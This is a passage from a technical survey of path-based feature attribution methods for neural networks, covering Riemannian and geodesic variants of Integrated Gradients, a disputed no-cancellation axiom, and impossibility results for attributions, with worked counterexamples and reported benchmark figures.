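The integral also needs directions at every other point of the path, where the tangent space is different. Parallel transport carries each uᵢ along the path without turning it, and it preserves lengths and angles. The result can depend on the route. For example, if an arrow is carried from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole, it returns at 90° to its original direction, even though it never turns relative to the surface.

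*A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (2026) uses the same rule to combine differentials from many points of a manifold at one central point, and argues that no intrinsic choice is more natural.

Let γ run from the base point o, which serves as the baseline, to p. Write Pₜu for the direction u after transport from p to γ(t). The path attribution form is

α(u, v) = ∫₀¹ dF(Pₜu) · g(Pₜv, γ′(t)) dt

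The first factor is the model's sensitivity in direction u, and the second is the component of the velocity in direction v. Costanza and Simpson run the path from p to o and add a minus sign, which gives the same number. The share of direction u is α(u, u). Riemannian Integrated Gradients (RIG) is this attribution when γ is a shortest geodesic between o and p.

#### Why the shares still sum to the change in output

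The sum of α(uᵢ, uᵢ) over an orthonormal basis is the trace of α. It equals F(p) − F(o) for every such basis and every smooth path:

1. Parallel transport preserves inner products, so the vectors Pₜu₁, …, Pₜuₙ form an orthonormal basis at γ(t).
2. The velocity is the sum of its components in that basis, γ′(t) = Σᵢ g(Pₜuᵢ, γ′(t))·Pₜuᵢ.
3. The differential is linear, so Σᵢ dF(Pₜuᵢ)·g(Pₜuᵢ, γ′(t)) = dF(γ′(t)), the rate at which the output changes along the path.
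4. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives F(p) − F(o).

The proof doesn't use the fact that γ is a geodesic. It doesn't need parallel transport either, because any orthonormal basis that varies smoothly along the path would give the same sum. The metric, the geodesic and the transport rule affect only how that sum is divided into shares.

In flat space, parallel transport leaves every vector unchanged, and the shortest geodesic is the straight line, with constant velocity x − x′. For the i-th coordinate direction, the first factor is ∂F/∂xᵢ and the second is xᵢ − xᵢ′. The integral of their product along the line is the IG share.

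### The running example as a matrix

The partial derivatives of x₁²·x₂ average 2/3 and 1/3 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the displacement is (1, 1). The entry of α in row i and column j is the i-th average derivative times the j-th displacement, so the matrix has rows (2/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Its diagonal entries, 2/3 and 1/3, are the IG shares.

A different orthonormal basis gives a different diagonal with the same sum. Costanza and Simpson propose using an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix obtained by averaging the original matrix with its transpose. The averaging leaves α(u, u) unchanged for every u and gives the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3). The shares in the proposed basis are the eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix.

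| Basis | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Turned by 45° | 1 | 0 |
| Eigenvectors (turned by about 36°) | 1.027 | −0.027 |
| Turned by about 9° the other way | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The eigenvalues, 1.027 and −0.027, are also the largest and smallest attributions that any unit direction can receive. The equal split in the last row is possible in any number of dimensions, because every symmetric matrix has an orthonormal basis in which its diagonal entries are all equal. A user who is free to rotate the axes can therefore always make every direction look equally important.

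The eigenvalues carry less information than their number suggests. The velocity of a geodesic stays parallel to itself, so the factor g(Pₜv, γ′(t)) is constant along the path. Write w for the velocity at p and c for the average of the transported gradients. Then

α(u, v) = g(c, u)·g(v, w)

The symmetric version of this matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

[F(p) − F(o) ± ‖c‖·‖w‖]/2

whatever the dimension. In flat space, an image with 10,000 pixels has at least 9,998 eigenvalues equal to zero. The formula also explains the second row of the table. A basis whose first vector points along the geodesic gives that vector the whole change, which is the property that the coordinate-consistency argument for IG demands of hidden layers.

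Reading attributions from the eigenvalues also has drawbacks. It breaks linearity, because each model has its own basis. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the functions x₁ and x₂ each have eigenvalues of about 1.207 and −0.207, but their sum has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalues also depend on units. Measuring x₂ in units half as large leaves the IG shares of x₁²·x₂ at 2/3 and 1/3, but changes the eigenvalues to about 1.268 and −0.268.

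A related method uses the same basis for every input. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, insert an extra layer that rotates a network's activations and then rotates them back, so the output doesn't change. For IG with a zero baseline, the share of a rotated direction is the activation's component in that direction times the component of the average gradient. They look for the directions with the highest average share over a dataset, which are the leading eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix averaged over that dataset. The averaged matrix can have more than two nonzero eigenvalues. On a curved manifold, the matrices for different inputs belong to different tangent spaces, so they would have to be transported to a common point before being averaged.

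*A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* does this with differentials, but its eigenvalues are averages of squared sensitivities, so they can't be negative and don't add up to a change in output.

### Isometry invariance is weaker than symmetry

Ordinary symmetry compares two interchangeable features, and on a general manifold there may be no features to swap. Costanza and Simpson replace it with isometry invariance. An isometry s is a map from the manifold to itself that preserves the metric, such as a rotation of a sphere. Write ds for its effect on directions. The axiom is

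A_{ds(u)}(s(p), F∘s⁻¹) = A_u(p, F)

so moving the input, the model and the direction together must leave the share unchanged.

They state that every path method satisfies this axiom, and that IG is therefore not unique in satisfying the generalised axioms. But the proposition behind this claim also changes the path from γ to s∘γ. A fixed rule such as "move x₁ first" does not change the path in this way, so it can violate the axiom. For example, let F = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let s swap the two features. The swap leaves the model, the baseline and the input unchanged, so the axiom requires equal shares, but the rule gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

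The proposition instead compares this path with its mirror image, which moves x₂ first. It is correct that x₁'s share on one path equals x₂'s share on the other, but this equality relates two different rules and doesn't show that either one treats the features equally. Lundstrom and colleagues state the ordinary symmetry axiom for a single method, which must use the same path to compute both shares.

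RIG keeps the base point fixed, but an isometry can move it. On the number line, let F(x) = x, with base point 0 and input 1. The attributions of any complete method then sum to F(1) − F(0) = 1. Shifting the function and the input by 1, but not the base point, gives the function x − 1 and the input 2, and the sum becomes 2. The axiom therefore fails for any complete method if the base point stays fixed.

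RIG satisfies the axiom if the isometry fixes the base point and only one shortest geodesic connects the base point to the input. Isometries preserve length, so they map that geodesic to the shortest geodesic from the base point to the new input, which is the path RIG uses.

### When the shortest path is missing or not unique

Costanza and Simpson define RIG only for connected manifolds that are compact, which roughly means finite in extent with no missing points. The Hopf–Rinow theorem then guarantees a shortest geodesic between any two points. But this definition excludes flat space, which extends forever, even though their theorem says that RIG equals IG there. It also excludes the Poincaré half-plane, a model of hyperbolic geometry that they mention as motivation.

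The gap is easy to close, because the Hopf–Rinow theorem also covers connected manifolds that are complete as metric spaces. Metric completeness is unrelated to completeness of attributions. It means that any sequence of points that get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. Flat space and the Poincaré half-plane are complete in this sense, but the plane with the origin removed is not. In that plane, paths from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) can have lengths arbitrarily close to 2, but no path of length 2 avoids the missing point. Completeness of the attribution still holds there for any smooth path that goes around the hole.

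Having more than one shortest path is a harder problem. Take a sphere of radius 1, let F be the height above the equator, and let o and p be the south and north poles. F rises from −1 at o to 1 at p, a total of 2, and every meridian is a shortest path between them.

Suppose the path follows one meridian at constant speed π. Along it, the model's sensitivity in the direction of travel is sin(πt), and the integral of π·sin(πt) from 0 to 1 is 2. The direction at right angles stays horizontal throughout, so it gets 0. In a fixed basis at the north pole whose first vector makes an angle θ with the meridian, the shares are

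2·cos²θ and 2·sin²θ

Depending on the meridian, the first direction can receive everything, nothing or anything in between. The total is always 2.

Isometry invariance doesn't determine a meridian either. Rotating the sphere about its vertical axis changes neither the poles nor the height function, so under the axiom every direction at the pole must have the same share, which must be 1. No single meridian gives this result, but an average over all of them does. Moving the base point slightly away from the south pole makes the shortest path unique again, but the shares then depend on the direction of the move, and an arbitrarily small shift can change them from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

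The ambiguity comes from dividing the total among tangent directions. If the same sphere is described in three Cartesian coordinates and F = x₃, every path method attributes the whole change of 2 to x₃ and nothing to the other two coordinates, along every meridian. These shares belong to coordinates of the surrounding space, which for image data are pixels. RIG instead assigns credit to directions within the surface, which for image data are directions along the data manifold that still have to be interpreted.

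Costanza and Simpson report no experiments and leave tests on data with different geometries to future work. They suggest applying RIG with existing methods that estimate a data manifold's metric and compute its geodesics. Until someone does that, the case for RIG rests on its definition. The trace identity can't strengthen that case because it holds for every metric and every path.

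## Geodesic paths: geometry taken from the data, the model or its output distribution

Several methods replace IG's straight line with a geodesic, a shortest path under some Riemannian metric. The metric can come from the data, the model's gradient or the model's predicted probabilities. The choice of metric doesn't affect completeness, as the trace identity for Riemannian Integrated Gradients implies. But completeness concerns only the two points the path actually joins, which are often not the baseline and input the user had in mind. Two short calculations disprove a theorem, presented with one of the methods, that a path is a geodesic if and only if its shares never cancel one another.

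### The data manifold and its tangent space

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all images. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A straight line between two points on such a surface generally leaves it. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁² in the data, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through (1/2, 1/2), but a data point with x₁ = 1/2 would have x₂ = 1/4. When its straight path leaves the surface, IG relies on gradients at points unlike anything in the training data.

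*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2024) gives two reasons for keeping the path on the data's surface. The first is that a classifier's score is saturated along much of the straight line from a black image, and the gradients there contribute mostly noise. The second comes from *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt et al., 2023), which found that attribution maps look more meaningful to people when they align with the data's tangent space, the directions that run along the surface.

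Following the surface doesn't by itself produce such a map, because each share depends on both the gradient and the direction of travel. On the curve x₂ = x₁², the tangent direction at (1, 1) is (1, 2). For the model x₁²·x₂, following the curve gives the shares (1/2, 1/2), about 18° from the tangent, while IG gives (2/3, 1/3), about 37° from it. The curved path comes closer here, but with another model the gradient could pull the shares further from the tangent. The finding is also about how readable a map is, and a readable map can still be wrong about a model that responds to directions off the surface.

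### Manifold IG: distances measured by a decoder

Zaher and colleagues learn the surface with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers z, called its latent code, and the decoder g turns a code back into an image. Their metric measures a small change in the code by how far the decoded image moves. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, the metric is

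G(z) = JᵀJ

The decoder g(z) = (z, z²) produces the curve from the example, and a small change dz moves the decoded point by √(1 + 4z²)·dz. Each code is a single number, so only one route connects two codes, and the metric affects only the speed along it. When a code has thousands of numbers, the metric also determines the route.

By a geodesic, Zaher and colleagues mean the shortest path overall. Their program searches for it in four steps:

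1. Place intermediate codes on the straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input.
2. Decode them and add up the squared distances between successive images.
3. Move the intermediate codes by gradient descent to reduce this sum, for at most 300 rounds.
4. Integrate the classifier's gradient along the decoded images.

Gradient descent may stop at a path that is only locally shortest.

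The path ends at the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, not at the photograph itself. It also starts at a reconstruction of the baseline. Zaher and colleagues add plain black and white images to the VAE's training data because it would otherwise reconstruct them poorly. The shares sum to

F(g(z_T)) − F(g(z₀))

where z₀ and z_T are the two codes. An image in their experiments has 110,592 colour values and its code has 9,216 numbers, so the reconstruction can lose detail.

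Zaher and colleagues train their classifiers on reconstructions, so in their experiments the endpoint is the kind of image the classifier was trained on. But for an existing classifier's prediction on the original photograph, the attributions leave the difference F(x) − F(g(z_T)) unexplained. Suppose a VAE that has learned the curve x₂ = x₁² reconstructs the input (1, 0.9) as (1, 1). The two shares for x₁²·x₂ are then 1/2 each and sum to 1, although the output at the input is 0.9. A final straight segment from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9) would add −0.1 to x₂'s share and correct the total, but it would leave the curve.

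The experiments used photographs of pets and flowers. One measure, infidelity, is the squared error in using the shares to predict how perturbations of the input change the output. Another test altered each photograph almost invisibly so that its IG map would resemble that of a different image, then compared the maps before and after the attack.

| Measure | Images | IG | Manifold IG |
|---|---|---|---|
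| Largest change in the map after a small change in the input (lower is better) | Pets | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| | Flowers | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | Pets | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| | Flowers | 15.26 | 3.46 |
| Similarity of the maps under attack, ResNet-18 (higher is better) | Pets | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| | Flowers | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The improvements are large, but they may not come from the geodesic. The attack targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design another against their method. A VAE also tends to remove small perturbations when it reconstructs an image, so a straight line between two reconstructions might also resist the attack. The numerical comparisons include neither that control nor Enhanced IG, an earlier method that draws a straight line between the latent codes. Enhanced IG and Manifold IG produced similar maps for one photograph, and Zaher and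 colleagues attribute the similarity to the surface being nearly flat there.

### Transport paths and their learned reference points

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* also takes its geometry from data, but its geodesic joins a simple reference distribution, such as normally distributed noise, to the distribution of the data. The method is designed to find the flow from the reference distribution to the data distribution with the lowest average squared speed. Each input lies on one trajectory of this flow, and the start of that trajectory is the input's reference point.

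In the ideal flow, every point travels in a straight line at constant speed. As the paper acknowledges, the attribution is then ordinary IG with a separate baseline for each input, so the geometry only determines which baseline is paired with which input.

The chosen baseline can be far from neutral. Suppose both features are standard normal in the reference distribution, and normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/4 in the data. The ideal flow pairs points that lie the same number of standard deviations from their means. The input (1, 1) is two standard deviations above the mean in each feature, so its reference point is (2, 2), where x₁²·x₂ equals 8. The shares are −14/3 and −7/3, which sum to −7. If the standard deviation of the data were 1/2, (1, 1) would be its own reference point and both shares would be zero.

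The ideal flow is unattainable for images, so the paper approximates it with Rectified Flow, a network trained to predict the velocity that carries noise towards images. The program runs the flow backward from the input x to find a reference point x̂₀, then forward to record the path. Numerical errors can make the forward run miss x, so the program replaces the last recorded point with x. This makes the input end of the identity exact, and the shares approximate F(x) − F(x̂₀).

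On a set of bird photographs, the completeness residual fell from 19.3% of the change in output with 10 steps to 5.3% with the default of 50 and 1.3% with 200. These figures don't show whether x̂₀ is a good reference point.

The learned paths were almost straight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they were on average 2.3% longer than the straight line between their endpoints. Compared with IG between the same two points, the learned path did slightly better when the test inserted pixels in order of attribution and slightly worse when it deleted them. The slight curvature therefore gave no consistent advantage.

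The choice of flow matters more. Flows trained from three random seeds gave feature scores with a rank correlation of 0.662. A second round of training, on the endpoint pairs from the first flow, raised the correlation to 0.882. The classifier was the same throughout, so any disagreement came from the flow.

### Geodesic IG: a metric from the model's gradient

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, object that a path confined to realistic data can hide a model's biases. Their method, Geodesic IG, takes its metric from the model under study. For a model with one output, the matrix is ∇F·∇Fᵀ, so the squared length of a small step dx is

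(∇F · dx)²

This is the square of the change in output that the step causes. The length of a path is therefore the total distance the output travels, with rises and falls both counted as positive:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |d/dt F(γ(t))| dt

Salek and Enguehard define a geodesic as the path with the smallest L overall. No path is shorter than |F(x) − F(x′)|, and every path on which the output never reverses has exactly that length. For x₁²·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output never falls on any monotone path, so every monotone path has length 1 and is a geodesic. These geodesics include one that attributes the whole change to x₁ and another that attributes it all to x₂.

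So the metric alone doesn't determine an attribution. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but they aren't unique elsewhere either, because moving along a contour of F adds no length to the path. This also leaves a gap in their argument that Geodesic IG preserves symmetry. For x₁·x₂, a path that moves x₁ first is one of the shortest, yet it attributes nothing to x₁ and everything to x₂.

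#### The metric that the graph search uses

For low-dimensional data, Salek and Enguehard sample points between the baseline and the input, connect each point to its nearest neighbours and find the path through this graph with the lowest total weight. The weight of an edge is its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it. This weight differs from length under the metric they define, because a step along a contour gets the same weight as a step of the same length across it. The two agree only when a step follows the gradient.

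The edge costs do determine an attribution for x₁²·x₂, as follows.

1. The gradient is (2x₁x₂, x₁²), which is zero wherever x₁ = 0. Moving up the x₂ axis from (0, 0) is therefore free.
2. Any other step costs at least the change in output it causes, with equality only if it follows the gradient. The cheapest conceivable route costs 1.
3. A curve that follows the gradient satisfies dx₂/dx₁ = x₁/(2x₂). The one that ends at (1, 1) is x₂² − x₁²/2 = 1/2, and it leaves the axis at (0, 1/√2).
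4. Going up the axis to that point and then along the curve costs exactly 1. The straight line costs √10/3, or about 1.05.
5. On the cheapest route, the shares are (4 − √2)/3 for x₁ and (√2 − 1)/3 for x₂, or about 0.86 and 0.14.

IG attributes 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. The geodesic attributes more to x₁ because x₂ increases mostly while x₁ is still zero, when changing x₂ has no effect on the output.

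Salek and Enguehard say that Geodesic IG retains all of IG's axioms, but a path that depends on the model breaks linearity. If we add 100·(x₁ + x₂) to the running example, the gradient becomes almost the same everywhere, so the geodesic is almost straight. The added function contributes 100 to each share on any path. Subtracting that leaves about 2/3 and 1/3 for x₁²·x₂, instead of the 0.86 and 0.14 it gets alone. Manifold IG and the transport method avoid this problem because their paths don't depend on the classifier.

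#### Endpoints and Equation 9

For images, where sampling enough points is impractical, Salek and Enguehard start from the straight line and use variational inference to fit a probability distribution of displaced paths that should stay near the line while avoiding steep regions. Their printed formula subtracts the gradient term from the quantity to be minimised, which would attract the path to steep regions, so that term's sign has to be reversed. They acknowledge that this procedure doesn't minimise length, so its paths are not true geodesics.

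The sampled paths can miss the baseline and the input because the optimiser tends to move their ends to nearby points with smaller gradients. Salek and Enguehard add a penalty for such deviations, which reduces them but doesn't rule them out. When a path misses, the shares sum to the difference in output between the points it actually reached. If a path for x₁²·x₂ ended at (0.95, 0.95) instead of (1, 1), the total would be 0.857 rather than 1. The paper reports no completeness residuals. Fixing both ends of the path would remove this source of error.

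There is another problem in the formula for the shares. If the path runs through the points p₀, p₁, …, p_N, the printed Equation 9 is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σₖ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(pₖ + t(pₖ₊₁ − pₖ)) dt

This multiplies the gradients of every segment by the displacement of the whole path. For a linear model, a feature's N integrals all equal its coefficient, so the shares sum to N times the change in output. For x₁²·x₂ on the straight line, 10 equal segments give shares of 20/3 and 10/3, which sum to 10 instead of 1.

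Completeness requires the sum to use each segment's own displacement. Dividing by N doesn't always fix a sum that lacks this. On the two-segment path that moves x₁ first, it gives shares of 1/2 and 2/3 instead of the correct 0 and 1.

The experiments probably used the correct formula, because Geodesic IG highlights black jets in one photograph with a black baseline, and Equation 9 would give zero to every pixel that equals its baseline. With the correct formula, such a pixel can get a nonzero attribution if its value leaves zero along the path and then returns. This solves IG's problem with black objects, but the pixel's attribution comes entirely from those changes along the path.

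#### Results on half-moons and photographs

The half-moons dataset has points in two interlocking crescents. Salek and Enguehard trained a small network to tell the crescents apart and ranked the test points by the sum of their shares' absolute values. Purity is the fraction of the top half of this ranking that the network assigns to the upper crescent. The table gives the area under the curve of purity against noise in the data. The maximum possible area is 0.6. The graph search used 15 neighbours per point.

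In the 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, they masked the highest-ranked pixels. Comprehensiveness measures how much this lowers the predicted probability, and the log-odds score measures how strongly the masked image counts against the original class. Higher is better for all three scores.

| Method | Half-moons | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
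| Geodesic IG, graph search | 0.531 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Geodesic IG, sampled paths | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Random ranking | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | none given |

Purity is a weak test of how a method divides the credit, because it uses only the sum of absolute values. A method that gave the whole change in output to the horizontal coordinate of every point would rank the points by the size of that change and score very well. The masking test depends on which pixels get the credit, and the gain in comprehensiveness over IG is considerable. But the paper gives no confidence intervals, and it tests one network on 100 images because the calculation took 23 hours on a GPU. The sampled paths are not geodesics, so the gain is evidence for avoiding steep regions but not for the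 theorem about geodesics.

### FRInGe: geodesics between predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, measure the distance between a classifier's predictions instead of the distance between its inputs. A prediction is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Fisher–Rao distance between predictions p and q is twice the angle between their points:

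d(p, q) = 2·arccos(Σ_c √(p_c·q_c))

The geodesic is an arc of a great circle. For example, the midpoint of the geodesic from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), whereas the plain average is (0.7, 0.3). Martino and Tschiatschek call this geometry canonical because its metric is, up to scale, the only one on predictions that is unchanged by transformations that preserve all statistical information.

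Their reference is the uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. The user doesn't supply a baseline image. The program starts at the input and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the arc from the current prediction to the uniform one into waypoints.
2. Find a direction in pixel space that moves the prediction towards the next waypoint. This uses the metric JᵀSJ, where J contains the derivatives of the logits (the class scores before the softmax) and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Additional terms limit the size of the change and keep the image smooth.
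3. Take a step, with one cap on the estimated change in prediction and another on the distance in pixel space.
4. Add up the gradient of the target class's logit along the steps, then reverse the sign so that the shares describe the change from the final image to the input.

The shares sum to approximately F_t(x) − F_t(x_T), where F_t is the target logit and x_T is the image reached at the last step. For a two-class model with logits x₁²·x₂ and 0, the prediction is uniform wherever x₁²·x₂ = 0. Without smoothing, small steps follow the gradient. From (1, 1), they move back along the curve x₂² − x₁²/2 = 1/2 and approach (0, 1/√2) instead of (0, 0). The shares are again about 0.86 and 0.14. Different inputs generally lead to different endpoints, so two explanations from the same model can have different baselines.

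The predicted probabilities don't determine the total either, because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves them unchanged. The logits x₁²·x₂/2 and −x₁²·x₂/2 therefore give the same predictions and the same path as before. But the target logit now changes by 1/2 instead of 1, and both shares are halved. Explaining the difference between the two logits would avoid this ambiguity.

Martino and Tschiatschek report separately how accurate the sum is and how close the final prediction comes to the uniform one. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and about 6.9 for complete certainty about one of 1,000 classes.

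| Network | Residual with the pixel cap | Residual without the cap | KL divergence without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4% | 25.8% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.4% | 31.3% | 1.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.8% | 23.9% | 1.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.7% | 53.5% | 2.44 |

Only ResNet-18 and VGG-19 have average residuals within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for IG. The residuals are relative to the change in the logit, so images with a small change may inflate the averages. The cap on pixel distance reduces the residual by shortening the steps, but it tends to leave the final prediction further from uniform, so FRInGe often stops before it reaches its reference.

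FRInGe had the highest average among eleven methods on five of six networks, and beat Geodesic IG on all six, on a score for how closely attributions match the rise in confidence as pixels are inserted. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur-IG and 0.443 for IG. Blur-IG did better than FRInGe when only the order of the pixels counted, with 0.563 against 0.492 on ResNet-18, although Martino and Tschiatschek point out that the test blurs images in much the same way as Blur-IG does.

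The geometry explains only part of FRInGe's results. Without the smoothing terms, the same Fisher–Rao steps produced speckled images and weaker scores. Smoothing, damping and the pixel cap also make the path depend on how the input is represented, even if the metric on predictions is canonical. Each explanation took 44 to 319 seconds, roughly 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

### No-cancellation completeness

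Salek and Enguehard's theoretical case for geodesics rests on a new axiom. No-cancellation completeness (NCC) requires that

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|

In the half-moons example, IG gives some points a large positive share for one feature and a large negative share for the other. The shares add up to the change in output, but their absolute values add up to more. For a complete attribution, NCC holds exactly when no two shares have opposite signs.

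Their theorem is that a path method satisfies NCC if and only if its path is a geodesic under the metric ∇F·∇Fᵀ. They assume that F is continuously differentiable, its gradient is nonzero along the path except at isolated points, the path is smooth and a geodesic exists. Each direction fails on a linear function that meets these conditions.

#### A geodesic that violates NCC

Let F = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1).

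1. The output rises from 0 to 1.
2. On the straight path (2t, t), the output at time t is 2t − t = t. It never reverses, so the path has length 1, the smallest possible, and is a geodesic.
3. The partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so the shares are 2 and −1.
4. The absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1.

No other path would help. F is additive, so every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives 2 and −1.

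The proof in Appendix A of the latest version goes from the geodesic equation to the claim that a geodesic's velocity is parallel to the gradient. In the example, the velocity (2, 1) is not parallel to the gradient (1, −1). The metric measures only movement along the gradient, so minimising length doesn't remove movement at right angles to it. The geodesic equation also requires the inverse of the metric's matrix, and ∇F·∇Fᵀ has no inverse when there are two or more features.

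Salek and Enguehard suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the metric to make it invertible, and they expect the theorem to hold approximately. For this F, the corrected metric is the same at every point, so its only geodesic from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is the straight line. The absolute values of the attributions still sum to 3, however small the correction.

#### A path that satisfies NCC but is not a geodesic

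Let F(x) = x, with baseline 0 and input 1, and let γ(t) = 4t − 3t². This path rises to 4/3 at t = 2/3 and then returns to 1.

1. Its length is 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, whereas the direct path has length 1. It is not a geodesic.
2. The only feature receives the integral of 4 − 6t, which is 1.
3. The output changes by 1, so NCC holds.

Here the proof relies on the inference that if a feature's share has a definite sign, its contribution at each moment must have the same sign. But on this path the contribution falls from 4 to −2 while its integral stays positive. A footnote supports the inference with the correct fact that a continuous function doesn't change sign if the integral of its absolute value equals the absolute value of its integral. However, NCC compares the integrals of different features and doesn't constrain the absolute value of a contribution at each moment.

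The proof's next step, that the velocity is parallel to the gradient because the contributions have constant sign, also fails. On the straight line for x₁²·x₂, both contributions are positive, but the velocity is (1, 1) and the gradient points along (2, 1).

#### What remains of the theorem

A weaker statement holds in one direction. If a path always follows the gradient without reversing, its velocity is λ∇F, where the scalar λ never changes sign. Feature i then contributes λ·(∂F/∂xᵢ)² at each moment. These contributions all have the same sign, so NCC holds. The output also never reverses, so the path is a shortest one.

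But such a path usually can't join two points chosen in advance. For x₁ − x₂, a path that follows the gradient from (0, 0) reaches only points of the form (s, −s), so it can't reach (2, 1). FRInGe can follow the gradient because it leaves one endpoint free. With logits x₁ − x₂ and 0, and without smoothing, it goes from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) and gives each feature a share of 1/2. The cancellation disappears because (2, 1) is now compared with (1.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 0).

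NCC can also hold without any special geometry. By non-decreasing positivity, every monotone path method satisfies NCC if F never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. One example is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

Requiring NCC for all models conflicts with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which together force shares of opposite sign for x₁ − x₂. Salek and Enguehard compare cancelling shares to hidden offsetting entries in a ledger, but here the entries are real, since the rise in x₁ added 2 to the output and the rise in x₂ subtracted 1.

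The ratio of the two sides of NCC is still a useful warning sign if one compares several paths. For x₁ − x₂, the ratio is 3 on every path, so the cancellation comes from the model. For x₁²·x₂, the cancellation comes from the path, because the ratio is 1 on every monotone path but 3 on the looping path whose shares are −1 and 2.

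## What a complete attribution does not establish

Completeness fixes only the sum of the features' attributions. A rule that always assigns the whole change in output to the first feature is complete, and so is a rule that splits the change equally. Linearity and the dummy axiom together exclude both rules. But even if a method satisfies all three axioms, a user generally can't tell from its attributions whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

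### The equal split

For x₁²·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first rule gives shares of (1, 0) and the second gives (1/2, 1/2). Some path methods give the same shares for this model, so one example can't show that a rule is trivial.

Of the six common axioms, the equal split fails only the dummy axiom. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, it attributes half the change in output to x₂, even though F does not depend on x₂.

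Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom determine the shares of every additive model, because each term's whole change must go to the single feature it depends on. For other models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau write F as its linear approximation at a chosen point plus a remainder. The axioms fix the shares of the linear part at gradient times displacement, so methods that satisfy them can differ only in how they divide the remainder. For x₁²·x₂ approximated at (1, 1), the linear part contributes 2 to the share of x₁ and 1 to the share of x₂. The remainder contributes −4/3 and −2/3 under IG, and −3/2 and −1/2 under the Shapley value.

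Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that every method satisfying the three axioms stays close to gradient times input when the model's second derivatives are small. They assume that the attributions change at most in proportion to the largest change in the model's output. Shapley values meet this condition, but IG doesn't. For example, the function sin(n(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −1 and 1, yet its IG shares between (0, 0) and (1, 1) are n and −n. Their bound therefore doesn't cover IG, although a similar bound for IG follows directly from how little the gradient changes along the line.

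### Predicting the effect of changing a feature

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. They test whether attributions support such inferences about counterfactual model behaviour, which here means how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed.

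They consider methods with two properties:

- Complete: the shares sum to F(x) minus the average output over a distribution of baselines. With a single baseline, this is the usual definition.
- Linear: if F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the share of feature i is what the method would give it for fᵢ alone.

This second property applies only to additive models, so it differs from the usual linearity axiom. It rules out the equal split, which would attribute part of the change in x₁ + 0 to x₂. Path methods and baseline Shapley values have both properties.

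The user has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with x₁ near the input or that it falls, and may apply any decision rule to the attribution, including a random one. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity, which is unrelated to the axioms of that name, is the probability that it correctly chooses the second, in the worst case over all models for which that one is true. For any rule that ignores the attribution, specificity and sensitivity sum to 1. For example, flipping a coin achieves 1/2 and 1/2, and always choosing the second hypothesis achieves 0 and 1.

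Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem requires the baseline, or part of the baseline distribution, to lie outside the neighbourhood being studied. It also requires a model class rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition if the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

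### Three models of one feature

One feature is enough to show the construction. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know what happens between 3/4 and 5/4.

| Model | Share of x | Slope near the input |
|---|---|---|
| x everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| 5x/3 up to 3/4, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
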